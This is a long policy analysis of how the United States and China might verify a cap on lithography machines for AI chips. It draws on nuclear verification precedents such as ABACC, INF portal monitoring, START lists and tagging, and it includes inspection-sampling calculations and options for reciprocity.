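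Neither government has shown any willingness to accept inspection. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote in September that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". His objection does not rule out a bilateral inspectorate, which would give third countries no authority over American companies. But Trump said on the day of the Shenzhen meeting that he would not allow strong regulation of the technology. In China, Yuyuan Tantian has called for rules on which incidents a country must report, how quickly, and what happens if it does not. Such rules would create obligations, but each country would still be reporting on its own conduct.

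The United States and China also lack a shared grievance. Argentina and Brazil both resented restrictions that outsiders placed on them, whereas China resents restrictions that the United States designed. A shared fear of losing control of AI could conceivably play the same role, since both governments now endorse human control. So far, that fear has led only to an agreement to talk and some general statements.

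Taiwan is a more serious obstacle than any of these. The dispute over the dams ended when engineers and diplomats found water levels that suited everyone. No similar compromise is available over who governs Taiwan. Xi raised the subject again in Shenzhen, and Trump replied, in Xinhua's account, that the United States did not support Taiwanese independence. TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, also has its main fabs in Taiwan. A US–China agreement would have to either include those fabs, which would raise the question of who could sign for them, or leave out some of the world's most important lithography machines.

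### Can rivals verify without trust?

The United States and the Soviet Union met hardly any of these conditions. Both had thousands of warheads, and neither trusted the other's intentions. Yet they agreed to limit their missiles in 1972 and admitted each other's inspectors in 1988. Someone who considers this the better precedent would argue that rivals shouldn't wait for trust before agreeing to verification, because they need verification when they don't trust each other.

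This is a good argument against treating ABACC's history as a list of requirements. Two governments can accept inspection out of self-interest, which is already the basis of the former officials' case for AI talks. But Washington and Moscow had advantages that the United States and China would lack with lithography. Each could photograph the other's missile silos from space, so they could sign their first limits without admitting inspectors, but a satellite that finds a fab cannot count the machines inside. They also had roughly comparable arsenals by 1972, which made a limit attractive to both, whereas China is well behind in chipmaking and many Americans want to keep it there.

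Even the superpowers had calmed their main territorial quarrel first, with an agreement on Berlin in 1971. They agreed on access and practical arrangements without settling who should own the city or changing their legal positions. That may be the most realistic model for Taiwan. The United States and China probably don't need to resolve its status before they begin counting lithography machines, but they would need enough calm that a crisis there did not end the inspections.

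### Possible first steps on lithography

The following sequence is inferred from the South American record, since neither government has proposed anything like it. It begins with small steps that either side could abandon without losing much.

The leaders could start by adding a technical group on chipmaking equipment to the existing AI dialogue. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two countries need a habit of talking. Argentine and Brazilian experts had one from the mid-1980s, when, according to Dunlap, their technical group met monthly to work out common rules. The new group would first need to agree on which machines to count and what to record about each. It would need officials from the US Commerce Department, which administers the chip controls, as well as from the Treasury, which leads the dialogue. Bessent has spoken of differences between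 the two departments over those controls. Disagreements among Brazil's agencies delayed mutual inspection there for years, so it would be better to include the reluctant department from the beginning.

Next, each country could invite engineers from the other to visit one older fab, such as one that makes chips for cars. Both countries have such plants, and the plants' secrets are worth less than those of a fab making AI processors. The visitors would learn almost nothing about national capacity, but the hosts would learn which parts of the building they needed to cover up, how long the tour took and what their own companies objected to.

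In the third step, the two countries would exchange machine counts, broken down by type and perhaps by site. Bessent said after Shenzhen that China was "probably many years behind" with its own chips, and a count would let American officials replace part of that guess with a figure. They could also check the count against the makers' delivery records. If China declared 500 imported immersion machines and the records showed 520, the technical group could ask about the missing 20 by serial number, and might learn that their owners had scrapped or resold them. This check would require the suppliers and their governments to share their records, and it would miss any machines that China had built itself.

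China would have good reason to hesitate, because a list of its machines and sites would help Washington target its next export controls. Beijing would probably ask American officials to promise not to use the list this way, but it could not easily tell whether they had kept the promise. A national total without locations would be safer to start with but harder to check. China would also learn less from an exchange of counts than the United States would, because American chipmakers already publish a good deal about their plants. It might therefore want something else in return, such as reliable access to spare parts for older machines.

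India and Pakistan have exchanged lists for decades without going any further. To avoid this, the United States and China could set a date for a trial inspection when they agree to exchange counts. They could hold it at the fab from the earlier visit. The operator would declare every lithography machine in the building, and a team from the other country would compare the serial numbers with the list. Money would not be an obstacle if the inspection took five people two days. Dunlap puts ABACC's entire budget at about $5 million a year, split equally between Argentina and Brazil.

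A trial in which everything matched would not be very informative, since the inspectors might have missed something. The two sides could agree to have the operator introduce a deliberate error, such as leaving one machine off the list or giving a false serial number, and record it in a sealed envelope. If the inspectors found the error, both governments would have some evidence that the method worked. If they missed it, the technical group could change the procedure and try again, without either country having to accuse the other of cheating.

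## Can inspection verify a limit as well as a ban?

Argentina and Brazil have each promised to have no nuclear weapons. The United States and China would both keep their lithography machines, so they would more likely agree to a limit on the number. A limit is harder to verify than a ban. If China promised to have no EUV machines, an inspector who saw one would have proof of a breach. But if each country were allowed 500, an inspector who counted 60 in a fab would learn very little, because all 60 might be lawful.

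ABACC has plenty of experience counting permitted uranium. But neither Argentina nor Brazil has a ceiling on how much uranium it may hold for peaceful use, so the agency has never had to decide whether a national total was too high.

Inspectors also can't just add up what they find at one site after another. In *Using Tags to Monitor Numerical Limits in Arms Control Agreements*, Fetter and Garwin (1989) imagine inspectors who find 30 missiles at one base in January, 40 at another in June and 50 at a third in December. The country might have 120 missiles, or it might have 50 and be moving them between bases. Inspectors could find out by visiting every base at once, but that would take a huge staff. Otherwise, they need an initial list of every item that is trusted by both sides, and a way to tell one item from another. The United States and the Soviet Union had to solve both problems for missiles.

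### Watching the factory gates

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. The two sides had destroyed 2,692 of them by May 1991, according to the State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)*. The treaty was harder to verify than a ban should be, because the Soviet Union wanted to go on making the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed but that looked very much like the banned SS-20.

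The Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk assembled SS-25s and had previously assembled SS-20s. The two missiles had similar first stages and left the plant in similar canisters on similar railcars. Their second stages differed in length by only 20 cm. An American inspector who saw a canister leave could not tell whether it held a permitted SS-25 or a banned SS-20, much as an inspector enforcing a cap on lithography machines cannot tell by looking at one machine whether it exceeds the cap. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) hosts a detailed history of the inspections that followed, *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*.

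The negotiators responded by posting up to 30 American inspectors beside the plant, day and night, for up to 13 years. The inspectors could not go inside, but at the gate they could weigh and measure any railcar big enough to hold an SS-20, and the treaty let them X-ray it to find the dimensions of the missile in its canister. Eight times a year they could also have a canister opened to look inside. Soviet managers could not know which canister the Americans would choose, so hiding an SS-20 in one would have been risky.

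Soviet inspectors watched a plant at Magna, Utah, which had made rocket motors for the banned Pershing II missile. The United States was not making a lookalike there, but opened the plant for reciprocity. FAS reports that 400 to 500 vehicles went in and out each week. The inspectors used a tape measure and a rod to check whether any large cargo was larger than the Pershing's first stage, which was 3.68 m long and 1.02 m across. American inspectors at Votkinsk spent much of the first year digging trenches and laying cables, and their X-ray system still did not work at the end of that year. Even a well-funded inspectorate may need a year or two before it can do everything its treaty allows.

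Gate monitoring suits large objects because inspectors can ignore any vehicle too small to carry one. Inspectors could likewise watch the factories that make lithography machines and count each new one as it leaves. This would matter most at China's own manufacturers, since no foreign supplier's records cover their output. The machines travel in crates, so negotiators would have to decide which crate counts as a machine. Under the 1991 START I treaty (text reproduced by Equipo Nizkor), the first stage of a missile stored in pieces counted as a whole missile. For lithography, the equivalent could be the projection optics, which are very hard to make and which every machine needs.

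Inspectors at a plant's gate learn only what leaves that plant. NTI's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* records that the United States was complaining of Russian violations of the INF Treaty by at least 2013, and the treaty ended in August 2019 when the United States withdrew. American monitors had stayed at the Votkinsk missile plant under START I until 2009, but a different manufacturer made the disputed missile.

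### Lists, serial numbers and surprise visits

START I and its successor New START, signed in 2010, set limits. New START allowed the United States and Russia 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how the two countries checked each other's numbers.

Each government first gave the other a list of its long-range missiles, launchers and bombers, with their locations, and kept the list up to date. Baker explains that this detail helps even when a government might lie. If Russia gives a figure for each base, an inspector can expose a false one by visiting that base. To disprove a national total, inspectors would need to know what is at many bases. A bare national total of lithography machines would be hard to check for the same reason.

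Each missile also had a unique identifier, usually its serial number, so inspectors could recognise one they had already seen elsewhere. If a list shows 50 numbered missiles at a base and inspectors find a 51st, or one whose number belongs to another base, they have found a discrepancy without having to count all the country's missiles.

Short notice made the lists hard to fake. Inspectors named the base they wanted to see only after landing in the country, and the host then had to stop moving missiles in or out. Under New START, they could pick a missile and count its warheads, which were covered to hide their design.

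The INF Treaty also required missiles awaiting destruction to be either at listed sites or in transit, with each journey lasting at most 25 days. A missile anywhere else would have been a violation even if the total was correct. A lithography agreement could copy this rule, so that any machine in an unlisted building would be a violation regardless of the national count.

New START inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. After the six months, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that Moscow had offered to keep the main limits, that Washington wanted a better agreement that included China, and that the two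 were not talking.

On 19 November, the day he met Trump in Shenzhen, Xi also hosted Russian president Vladimir Putin. The three leaders promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) points out that China has less reason to accept a cap because it has a little over 600 warheads, while Russia and the United States probably have more than 5,000 each.

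No treaty now limits the long-range nuclear weapons of the United States, Russia or China. The United States and Russia can still count each other's missile silos by satellite, although they know less than before about the warheads inside. If a lithography agreement lapsed, the United States and China would each have an ageing list of the other's machines and no comparable way to update it.

### Tagging 500 machines

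Fetter and Garwin proposed using tags to give a cap the advantage of a ban. The inspecting side makes exactly as many tags as the cap allows items, and each permitted item gets one. Any item without a tag is then forbidden.

Suppose China is allowed 500 lithography machines and has put a tag on each. American inspectors visit a fab with 60 machines and find valid tags on 59. The remaining machine shows that China has exceeded the limit, because all 500 permitted machines have tags. The inspectors do not need to know whether China has 501 machines or 600.

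An untagged machine does not prove that China has exceeded the cap if some tags are unused. If only 480 machines are tagged, the untagged one could be China's 481st, which is within the cap. The agreement should therefore treat a missing tag as a violation in itself, and inspectors could keep the spare tags until new machines arrive.

Inspectors who find one untagged machine also don't know how large the violation is. If it is the only one, China is 0.2% over the cap of 500. By the round numbers given earlier for an EUV machine, it could print about three million AI chips a year, compared with 1.5 billion for the 500 lawful machines. Fetter and Garwin thought a hidden stock of weapons would matter militarily only if it was a sizeable fraction of the permitted stock. So a cap is harder to verify than a ban, but missing a few machines matters less under a cap.

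How much undetected cheating the United States and China can tolerate is a political choice, as *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) argues about verification generally. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to police a nuclear test ban and the United States wanted seven, but neither number followed from the science.

A tag has to go on a part that the machine needs and that is hard to swap. Fetter and Garwin would tag a tank's turret, because a crew could unbolt a tagged fender and use it to pass off other tanks as tagged. The projection optics would again be the natural choice in a lithography machine. One simple tag is a serial number under a layer of glitter paint. The flakes settle at random, and inspectors can photograph their reflections from several angles to compare on later visits.

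A fab might well refuse to let anyone put glitter on its most delicate equipment. *Minimally Intrusive Verification of Deep Nuclear Warhead Reductions* (DeLand, Glaser and colleagues, 2017) revisits the "buddy tag", which stays near an item without touching it. When inspectors arrive, the host must produce one tag for every item, and sensors in the tags show whether someone has just brought the tags in from another site.

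Tagging the machines would cost little. Fetter and Garwin (1990), in *Tags*, calculated that tags for 142,200 tanks, guns, aircraft and other weapons would cost about $2 billion even at $15,000 each, the price of a new car at the time. At that price, 500 tags for lithography machines would cost $7.5 million, about 2% of the price of the most expensive EUV machine.

### What a tag leaves open

Tags cannot reveal a machine in a building that inspectors never visit. They do make such a machine less useful, because its owner cannot safely bring it into a declared fab or send it to a declared workshop for repair. It needs its own spare parts, technicians and secret fab. Fetter and Garwin expected a parallel system of this kind to be expensive and to involve many people, any of whom might talk. But a cap gives a cheat some help that a total ban would not, because engineers can train on the lawful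 machines and suppliers can make a few more parts than those machines need.

A cheat might also copy the tags. In *Tags*, Fetter and Garwin imagine an army that has 20,000 tanks with painted numbers and adds 2,000 more with duplicate numbers. Inspectors who check a small sample every week would need about a year to have an even chance of seeing the same number twice. If nobody could copy the tags, a single visit to one base would give them a 98% chance of finding a tank without a genuine tag. *Tags* suggests that the inspecting side could offer a prize for forging a tag before a treaty adopts it.

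Even with perfect tags, inspectors would probably never see an untagged item. Fetter and Garwin point out that a government hiding one would find an excuse to delay or refuse the inspection, because a refusal would be less damaging than a photograph of the item. An agreement would therefore have to make refusal a violation. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) raise this option for AI in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*.

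Finally, a tag would not show what a machine was printing. Fetter and Garwin faced a similar problem with cruise missiles, which may carry conventional warheads in peacetime and nuclear ones in a crisis. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari note that the nerve agent sarin has no civilian use, whereas the same processors can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. What a lithography machine printed would not matter if an agreement capped only the number of machines, because any use of a permitted machine would be lawful. If the agreement also restricted which chips the machines printed, inspectors would need a separate check on use, perhaps against a declaration, as in Euratom.

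The two governments would also need to agree on what counts as a lithography machine. Fetter and Garwin give the example of an inspector who meets an armed man in uniform without a tag and is told that he is a policeman, not a soldier. If an owner rebuilt an old machine to print finer patterns, there could be a similar dispute over whether it counts.

### Machines, wafers or chips?

Arms control negotiators have often limited what they could count, even when they were more worried about something else. SALT I capped missile launchers in 1972, partly because each side could monitor them, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982). The United States and the Soviet Union then put several warheads on each missile, so the number of warheads rose steeply despite the cap. Fetter notes in *A Comprehensive Transparency Regime For Warheads and Fissile Materials* that even START II, a later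 treaty limiting warheads on missiles and bombers, left out those in storage.

A lithography agreement could go wrong in a similar way. It would aim to limit AI chips, but it could cap the machines, the wafers they expose, or the chips themselves. No published study seems to compare these options, so the comparison here is an inference from how fabs work.

| Cap on | What inspectors would have to observe | How a fab could get round it |
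|---|---|---|
| Machines held | Tags or serial numbers, on occasional visits | Hide machines, or make lawful ones faster |
| Wafers exposed | A sealed counter on every machine, all the time | Tamper with the counter, or fit more chips on a wafer |
| AI chips made | Finished chips at testing and packaging plants, all the time | Overstate defects, or design chips just outside the definition |

A cap on machines needs the least observation, because the machines are large and usually stay in one place for years. But the number of machines is only a rough guide to how many chips they make. If engineers sped up each machine from 150 wafers an hour to 200, output could rise by a third without any new machines. Daley sees the same weakness in limits on the computing power used to train AI, since better algorithms get more out of the same computation. In both cases the governments would have to revise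 the limit regularly.

A cap on wafers would account for how fast each machine runs, but inspectors at the factory gate could not count wafers because they are too easy to carry. An SS-20 missile needed a railcar, whereas one person can carry a box of 25 wafers, which could hold 1,500 AI chips at 60 per wafer. Each lithography machine would therefore need a sealed counter. The counter would record exposures, so a wafer exposed 20 times would be counted 20 times. Inspectors would need to know the manufacturing recipe to convert the reading into wafers. The counter also could not distinguish a phone processor from an AI chip, so the cap would restrict the whole chip industry.

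A cap on AI chips would serve the purpose most directly but would require the most observation. The governments would have to define an AI chip, and companies would then design products that fell just short of the definition. Nvidia did this when it made the A800 and H800 for China under American export controls.

Inspectors would also have to follow the chips through testing, when the operator rejects defective ones. Suppose 40 of the 60 chips on each wafer work but the operator reports only 38. Over the roughly 52,000 wafers that one EUV machine could support in a year, the operator could divert more than 100,000 working chips. Nuclear inspectors have the same difficulty with uranium losses small enough to fall within measurement error. Testing a random sample of the rejected chips would help, but it would take much more work than counting machines.

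It would probably make sense to count machines first and add chips later. Inspectors could then check each count against the other. If a fab had enough machines for three million AI chips a year and declared one million, inspectors would know to ask what else it was printing.

### The record of nuclear verification

Baker reviewed the record of three kinds of nuclear agreement: nonproliferation treaties, the limits that Washington and Moscow placed on their own weapons, and test bans. For each kind of agreement, the strongest widely used inspection or monitoring system has had no known major failure and has detected the few known attempts at serious violations. Weaker systems have failed. Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret nuclear facilities under ordinary IAEA safeguards, which negotiators had designed mainly for declared sites. Iraq did some of its secret work in buildings next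 to those that inspectors visited.

The record is less reassuring about caps than it seems, because Baker found no generally accepted case of either superpower trying to keep far more long-range weapons than a treaty allowed. He describes the systems as untested against such an attempt. Inspection may have deterred cheating, or neither government may have wanted to cheat. Under the treaties with extensive inspections, the only American or Russian accusation of serious, secret cheating concerned the INF Treaty, which was a ban.

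Baker is nevertheless cautiously optimistic about AI. All the strongest nuclear verification systems followed weaker ones, and the superpowers inspected intermediate-range missiles before long-range missiles, which mattered more to them. He recommends building an incomplete system early and giving it powers that governments can extend quickly. His advice concerns AI chips with built-in features that help inspectors check how owners use the chips, but it would apply equally well to a count of lithography machines.

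The 2025 paper by Baker and colleagues covers use in more detail. It separates checking that declared computing was what its owner claimed from checking that nobody did large-scale computing in secret, and describes six largely independent ways to carry out these checks. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The others are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence work. A determined cheat could probably get round the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress on them, while the methods that rely on people could offer some assurance with little preparation.

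These methods would complement a cap on lithography machines. The number of machines limits how many new chips could have gone into hidden data centres, although it does not cover chips made before the count began. Checks on data centres would show how owners were using the chips, which no tag on a lithography machine could do. Whistleblowers could help with both, since a hidden lithography machine would need technicians to keep it running.

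## What is equal treatment when the two lithography fleets differ?

New START allowed the United States and Russia the same number of warheads, so it made sense to allow each the same number of inspections. The American and Chinese lithography fleets are much less alike, so a rule that treats them equally in one respect will treat them unequally in another. China has several hundred immersion DUV machines and no confirmed EUV machines. The United States has both types, but its leading chip designers have most of their chips made in Taiwan and South Korea.

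### How many machines are there?

No full count of lithography machines by country seems to be public. *The Lithography Loophole* (Fedasiuk and Torres, 2026), written for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, estimates China's fleet at several hundred immersion machines. It attributes to Chinese buyers 70% of the 129 immersion machines that ASML sold worldwide in 2024. That is about 90 machines, which leaves about 39 for the rest of the world, including the United States.

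AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* says China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024. That figure probably covers only immersion machines, because ASML sold 374 DUV machines of all types in 2024 alone and China was its largest market. If so, about half of the four years' imports arrived in 2024, when Chinese chipmakers were stocking up before Dutch export controls tightened. The figure is compatible with the estimate of "several hundred" if China also bought many machines before 2021 or after 2024, but an agreement would need a more precise number.

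Fedasiuk and Torres want tighter export controls, and their estimates of the Chinese fleet's capacity are somewhat high. They assume each machine can make up to 2.4 million exposures a year, which would mean processing 275 wafers an hour without stopping for maintenance. Much of the fleet prints ordinary chips, so its size alone is a poor measure of how many AI chips China makes.

EUV machines are fewer and easier to estimate. According to a press report on SemiWiki (2024), an online forum for the chip industry, the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC had more than 100 of them in 2023, or 56% of the world's total, which implies at least 180 worldwide. ASML's *Financial performance*, a section of its annual report, records sales of 44 more in 2024 and 48 in 2025, for a total of about 270. TrendForce, a market research firm, reports that ASML expects to ship around 65 standard EUV machines in 2026. There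 may therefore be about 335 by the end of 2026, although the 2023 figure is weak and some early machines may have been retired.

ASML's sales by region give a rough idea of where new machines go. According to Tom's Hardware, China bought 33% of ASML's machines in 2025, South Korea 25%, Taiwan 22% and the United States 12%. The article describes these as shares of units, but they may be shares of sales by value. If they are shares of units, the United States bought about 39 machines of all types, out of the 327 lithography machines ASML sold that year. If they are shares of value, it spent about €2.9 billion of the €24.5 billion ASML earned from lithography machines and some measuring equipment, which is enough for about 15 EUV machines at €200 million each and nothing else. China must then have received well over a third of the machines, because it bought only the cheaper types.

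| | EUV machines | Immersion DUV machines | Share of ASML's sales, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Some, no public count | No public count | 12% |
| China | None confirmed | Several hundred | 33% |
| Taiwan | More than 100 at TSMC in 2023 | No public count | 22% |
| South Korea | Some, no public count | No public count | 25% |

The pattern changed in 2026. Wccftech's *ASML Sees Memory Chip Orders Explode Past Logic for the First Time* puts South Korea's share at 45% in the first quarter, Taiwan's at 23%, China's at 19% and America's still at 12%. China's share fell to 14% in the second quarter, according to TrendForce, although ASML expected it to be about 20% for the year. Demand for memory chips, which South Korean companies make in large numbers, drove much of the change.

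Which country has the larger fleet depends on what negotiators count. China probably has more immersion machines on its territory than the United States does, but the United States has more EUV machines. If negotiators also count the machines in Taiwan and South Korea that print chips for American companies, the American side is far ahead in EUV and may be ahead in immersion machines too. China would have good reason to insist on including them, since a cap on fabs in Arizona would do little to limit the American chip supply if Nvidia could order more chips from Taiwan. Counting those machines would require the consent of the Taiwanese and South Korean governments.

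A plain count also treats machines of very different value as equal. Fedasiuk and Torres estimate that a Chinese fab needs one and a half to two times as much machine time per wafer as TSMC needs with EUV. Negotiators could use that ratio as a first guess for weighting DUV and EUV machines, but it leaves out China's higher rate of defective chips. The weights would also need regular revision. ASML upgraded many EUV machines in its customers' fabs during 2025, and Tom's Hardware mentions reports that Chinese firms have had older DUV machines upgraded on the grey market.

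### China's own machines

Until recently, China imported nearly all its advanced lithography machines. In July 2026, Reuters reported that a state-owned company, Shanghai Aishengna, had begun mass-producing immersion machines (The Straits Times, 2026, *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools*). It reportedly planned to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, for customers including SMIC, China's leading maker of processors. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) compares the five with ASML's 130 a year. The Chinese machines still need testing and perform far worse than ASML's.

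Even so, 25 domestic machines by the end of 2027 would complicate a baseline inventory more than 25 imported ones would. ASML knows what it has sold and services many of its machines in China itself. Aishengna has no website and has disclosed nothing about its operations, so the only records of its output would be Chinese.

It is harder to say when China will have machines good enough to replace imports. AI Futures Project, an American AI forecasting group, made an estimate from ASML's history in June, a few weeks before the news about Aishengna. It judged the best Chinese immersion prototype to be about as good as ASML's machines of 2007. ASML and its customers took another 8 to 11 years to reach the 7-nanometre generation of chips, the most advanced that China now makes in quantity. Adding that to 2025 gives 2033 to 2036 for China to reach that generation with its own machines. The same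 method gives 2037 to 2039 for large-scale use of Chinese EUV machines.

These dates are based on ASML's pace of development. China may well be faster, because Chinese developers know which of ASML's approaches worked, have hired some of ASML's former staff and can take apart its older machines. AI Futures Project also expects AI to speed up the work by an uncertain amount. The forecast is for large-scale production of advanced chips, so Aishengna's first machines do not refute it, but they mean that an agreement signed now would have to cover Chinese manufacturers from the start.

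China's EUV work is at an earlier stage. In December 2025 Reuters reported a prototype that produced EUV light but no working chips. It was built with parts salvaged from older ASML machines and others bought second-hand. In October 2026 a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, unveiled an EUV light source that it said was 90% Chinese-made. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, estimates that the light source is three to five years from mass production. Its output is 15 watts, while ASML's production machines use 250 watts or more, so each exposure would take at least 16 times as long.

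Experts quoted in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China can build a viable EUV machine within ten years. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, suspects that Beijing publicises prototypes partly to persuade Washington that export controls are pointless. A government with that motive might overstate its fleet in a declaration as readily as understate it. Negotiators would also have to decide when a country must declare a prototype. The safest rule would be to require a declaration as soon as the machine can project a pattern onto a wafer, long before it can make chips for sale.

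### The dispute over an EUV machine

In June 2026 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told ASML's executives that Washington believed one of the company's EUV machines could be operating in China. ASML denied this, saying it had never shipped an EUV machine, or any part specially designed for one, to China (Gore-Langton 2026, *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China*). It argued that a machine the size of a school bus, which weighs about 180 tonnes and needs constant servicing, could hardly be moved to China or run there without the company knowing.

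Unnamed American officials said they had evidence that ASML might not have acted in good faith, but showed none, according to NL Times' *US commerce secretary raises concerns over reports ASML machine reached China* (2026). The Dutch foreign ministry replied that it enforced the export restrictions "very strictly". American officials had raised similar suspicions before, also without publishing evidence.

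ASML's argument about size and servicing is persuasive against the claim that a complete machine is making chips in China, but weaker against the claim that a machine was assembled there from parts. The prototype that Reuters described contains ASML components and produces EUV light, so someone could call it an ASML machine in China even if ASML had never shipped one there. Nobody has said publicly that Lutnick meant this, but it would explain how both sides could believe what they were saying.

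An agreed baseline could settle part of the dispute without anyone entering a Chinese fab. ASML could list the serial numbers of every EUV machine it has sold, about 335 in total, and each owner could show inspectors its machines. If inspectors found all of them outside China, no complete ASML EUV machine would be in China. This check would not rule out a Chinese-built machine or one made from spare parts, so China would also have to declare its prototypes.

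Immersion machines are harder to verify because China has hundreds of them, some bought second-hand, and now makes its own. Inspectors would have to see each one at least once to confirm the starting list.

The two countries need a baseline list of existing machines before they set limits. Suppose they agree that China will have no EUV machines, and in the third year inspectors find one in a laboratory in Shenzhen. The United States would call it a breach. China could answer that it was an old prototype both governments knew about when they signed. Without that list, neither could prove its case. Any rule that sets inspections in proportion to a fleet's size also requires both sides to agree on that size.

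### Four meanings of reciprocity

China's foreign ministry and the US treasury secretary have both asked for balance in their dealings, but neither has said what balance would mean for inspections. It could mean at least four things:

- *Equal numbers.* Each country carries out the same number of inspections in the other.
- *Equal shares.* Each inspects the same percentage of the other's fleet.
- *Equal chance of detection.* Each has the same probability of discovering a given violation.
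- *Equal burden.* Inspections cost each country the same amount of staff time, money or lost production.

If the fleets are the same size and type, one rule can satisfy all four. If one has 300 machines and the other 100, ten inspections in each would cover 3% of the first fleet and 10% of the second.

Production losses are probably the least important part of the burden. If inspectors stopped 30 machines for an hour each, a fleet of 100 machines that each run 7,000 hours a year would lose 30 of its 700,000 machine-hours. An hour on an EUV machine is worth more than an hour on an immersion machine, but the loss would be small for either. Companies would worry more about what the inspectors saw and how many company engineers had to accompany them.

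### The chance of finding a violation

Inspectors who choose machines at random can calculate their chance of finding at least one that breaks the rules:

P = 1 − C(N−r, n) ÷ C(N, n)

Here P is the probability that inspectors find at least one machine that breaks the rules, N is the number of machines in the fleet, r is the number that break the rules, and n is the number that inspectors examine. C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n machines from N, and C(N−r, n) is the number of ways to choose n machines that all follow the rules. C(N−r, n) divided by C(N, n) is the probability that inspectors find no violations, and subtracting it from 1 gives P.

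Suppose one country has 300 machines and the other has 100, and each has secretly altered ten so that they print finer patterns than the agreement allows. Inspectors examine 30 machines in each country and recognise an altered machine whenever they examine one. Their chance of finding at least one is about 66% in the larger fleet and 98% in the smaller. To reach 98% in the larger fleet, they would have to examine 93 machines, about three times as many.

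Suppose each country has altered a tenth of its machines, 30 in the larger fleet and ten in the smaller. With 30 inspections in each fleet, the chances of inspecting at least one altered machine are nearly equal, at 96% in the larger fleet and 98% in the smaller.

The result is different if inspectors examine a tenth of each fleet, which means 30 machines in one country and ten in the other.

| Machines examined | Ten altered in each fleet | A tenth of each fleet altered |
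|---|---|---|
| 30 in each fleet | 66% and 98% | 96% and 98% |
| A tenth of each fleet | 66% and 67% | 96% and 67% |

*The first figure in each pair is for the fleet of 300 and the second for the fleet of 100.*

Conducting the same number of inspections in each country gives both about the same protection if violations increase in proportion to fleet size. If the number of altered machines is fixed regardless of fleet size, inspecting the same share of each fleet gives about equal protection instead. Which rule is fairer depends on the harm the agreement is meant to prevent.

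If the two governments fear a secret project that needs a certain number of AI chips, the larger fleet should receive more inspections. Ten altered machines can make as many forbidden chips in a country with 300 machines as in a country with 100. If the governments instead want to preserve the existing balance between them, equal numbers of inspections would be reasonable. Adding ten machines to a fleet of 100 changes the ratio between the fleets by 10%, while adding ten to a fleet of 300 changes it by about 3%.

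An agreement to limit dangerous AI would probably have to judge harm mainly by how many chips a secret training project could get, rather than by their share of the national total, because the project needs a certain number to work. The country with more machines would therefore face more inspections. Each government would be tempted to choose the way of judging harm that led to fewer inspections of its own fabs.

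The formula also assumes that inspectors can choose any machine in the country, but in practice they visit fabs. Suppose the 300 machines are spread evenly across ten fabs and inspectors examine all 30 in one of them. If the ten altered machines are all in a single fab, inspectors have only a 10% chance of choosing that fab and finding any. The agreement should therefore let inspectors spread their 30 checks over several sites, even though that means more travel.

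Repeating the inspections raises the chance of detection. If inspectors drew a new random sample each year and the ten altered machines stayed in place, a 66% chance in one year would become about 88% over two years and 96% over three. The two sides might accept unequal odds in any one year if both could expect to find a lasting violation before it did much damage.

These odds don't apply to a machine missing from the list, because inspectors cannot draw it in a random sample. Inspecting an equal share of each fleet is especially unsuitable here, because China would presumably declare no EUV machines. A one-tenth share would then mean no EUV inspections in China, even though Washington has suspected that China has a hidden EUV machine. Inspectors would need a separate right to visit undeclared sites.

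### How other agreements divided inspections

Argentina and Brazil each pay half of ABACC's budget, but in 2024 the agency's inspectors spent 156 inspector-days in Argentina and 387 in Brazil.

| ABACC, 2024 | Argentina | Brazil |
|---|---|---|
| Facilities | 50 | 25 |
| Inspections | 52 | 60 |
| Unannounced inspections (included above) | 2 | 15 |
| Visits to check a plant's design | 39 | 22 |
| Inspector-days | 156 | 387 |
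| Inspector-days per facility | 3.1 | 15.5 |

The inspectors follow the same rules in Argentina and Brazil, but the amount of inspection depends on the plants. Argentina received more visits, 91 to 82, while Brazil received far more days of inspection. More than half of Argentina's facilities are small laboratories, storage facilities and similar sites, while Brazil has three of the five enrichment facilities and had the long transfer of used fuel at Angra 2. Someone looking only at visits or only at days could argue that one country was treated worse.

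Cross-inspection also divides the work unevenly between the two countries' inspectors. Because Argentines inspect Brazilian plants, the 28 Argentines ABACC called up in 2024 worked about 14 days each on average, and the 27 Brazilians about six. Under a lithography agreement, the country with the smaller fleet would likewise have to supply more inspectors, and China might have to train many if the agreement covered Taiwan and South Korea.

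New START allowed the United States and Russia up to 18 inspections each a year, ten at bases with deployed missiles or bombers and eight at places that held only undeployed ones. The equal quota was easy to explain to legislators, and neither government had to concede that it needed more watching than the other. It was fair because the two countries had similar forces, so an equal quota may not be fair for the United States and China, whose lithography fleets differ.

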